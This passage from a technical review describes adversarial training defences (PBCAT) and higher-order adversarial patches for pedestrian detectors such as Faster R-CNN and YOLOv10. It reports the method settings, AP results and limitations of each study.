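Here $L_d$ is the detector's ordinary training loss and $y$ is the list of true objects. If $\delta$ is a faint perturbation over the whole image, finding it takes a few gradient steps. A patch also needs a position, which earlier methods chose by trying several. Those methods were designed for classifiers and used one patch per image, but an image for a detector may need a patch on every object. Li and colleagues calculate that one such method would require $n(t+k)$ passes through the network for each weight update, for $n$ objects, $t$ trial positions and $k$ gradient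 steps. With seven objects, ten positions and ten gradient steps, that is 140 passes.

PBCAT avoids the search for positions:

1. Place a square at a random position in each object's box, with a probability of 50%. The square's side is 28% of the length of the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the 32 with the largest gradients, where changing the pixels affects the loss most.
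3. Change the pixels in these small squares by up to 64 colour levels, and those in the whole image by up to 4.
4. Use the same pass to update the perturbation and the weights, and reuse each batch of images eight times.

For a pedestrian in a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the large square is 63 pixels wide, and the 32 small squares together cover 10% of the box. The patch's position is random because the detector could otherwise learn to predict the object's box from it.

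The faint perturbation is meant to prepare the detector for clothing, which covers much more of a person than a small patch does. Enlarging the patch made the detector less robust, probably because a large, strong pattern destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn anything. A faint perturbation covers the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people at an IoU of 0.5. The Thys patch was tested on INRIA photographs, and the two clothing patterns on computer-generated people in photographed scenes. Li and colleagues recomputed every attack against the trained detector. A dash marks a value they don't report.

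| Training | Clean, INRIA | Thys patch | Clean, generated people | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint perturbations only (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | – | 35.4 | – | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint perturbations | – | 72.8 | – | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

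PBCAT lowers accuracy by less than a point on clean INRIA photographs and raises it by six points on clean images of generated people. Training on square patches alone did not improve robustness, even against the square Thys patch. Most of the improvement against that patch comes from the faint perturbations, and most of that against clothing comes from choosing the small squares by their gradients.

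These scores are far better than those of the removal defences under adaptive attack, but they depend heavily on the settings. When Li and colleagues kept 70% of the small squares instead of 50%, the score against AdvTexture fell from 60.2 to 19.0. If they chose the settings by looking at these same attacks, a new kind of pattern might do more damage than the table shows. The scores also depend on the IoU limit. Hu and colleagues found that AdvTexture mostly makes Faster R-CNN draw badly fitting boxes, so part of PBCAT's gain may come from better boxes around people the detector would have found anyway.

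The benefit also varies between detectors. With PBCAT, the transformer detector DN-DETR scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture, while the one-stage detector FCOS scored 26.0 against AdvCaT and 55.1 against AdvTexture. Against the Thys patch, FCOS scored 58.0 with PBCAT, which the paper compares with 29.9 for AdvOD. However, FCOS with ordinary training scored 53.9, so PBCAT's gain over no defence is only about four points.

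Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight Nvidia RTX 3090s, compared with 34 hours with AdvOD. The other two detectors took about 50% longer to train with PBCAT than with AdvOD. Li and colleagues didn't train a model from YOLO, the most widely used family of detectors, because their method starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on a large set of images. No such backbone exists for current YOLO versions, so they can't yet use the defence.

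The physical evidence is four videos from the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. PBCAT detected the people wearing the adversarial clothes in most frames, but the clothes were made to fool other detectors, so the videos don't show how well it would detect people in clothes designed against it.

### Patches computed on hardened detectors

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) alternated between attacking a detector and training it to resist the attack. They computed a patch on an ordinary YOLOv10 and trained the detector with that patch pasted onto people. They then computed a second-order patch on the hardened detector and trained it again with the new patch, repeating the cycle until they had hardened the detector five times.

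They ran four versions of this contest, computing either one patch or three in each round and training on either the latest patches alone or all patches so far. They then tested every detector against newly computed patches of every order, and subtracted the loss that plain grey patches cause by covering part of the person.

On clean images, the ordinary detector had an AP of 0.59, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and grey patches lowered it to 0.52. In the simplest version, with one patch per round and none from earlier rounds, adversarial patches lowered AP by another 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. Hardening the detector barely changed its AP on clean images.

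Every hardened detector resisted first-order patches better than the ordinary one did, but higher-order patches did more damage. With three patches per round, a detector trained only on the latest ones resisted the previous round's patches less well than its predecessor had. Training on all earlier patches as well solved this problem, but the detectors still recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

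They also tested the patches on 21 unhardened detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLO12 families. When the training used only the latest patches, second-order patches did more damage than first-order ones, but later orders became weaker. When the training used all earlier patches, the damage tended to grow with each order, though not steadily. The claim that higher-order patches transfer better is therefore only partly true.

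The result applies most directly to training on a small stock of finished patches, at most 15 in these experiments. PBCAT computes new perturbations throughout training, so it might be more robust over several rounds, but nobody has tested this. In PBCAT's published results, Li and colleagues tested the equivalent of a second-order patch by recomputing the Thys patch on the hardened Faster R-CNN, and it still lowered AP from 95.4 to 77.6.

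Bayer and colleagues can't say whether the patches or the detectors would eventually prevail. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute, which limited the number of rounds. They also tested only the detection of people, and didn't look for the settings that produce the strongest patches or the most resistant detectors.
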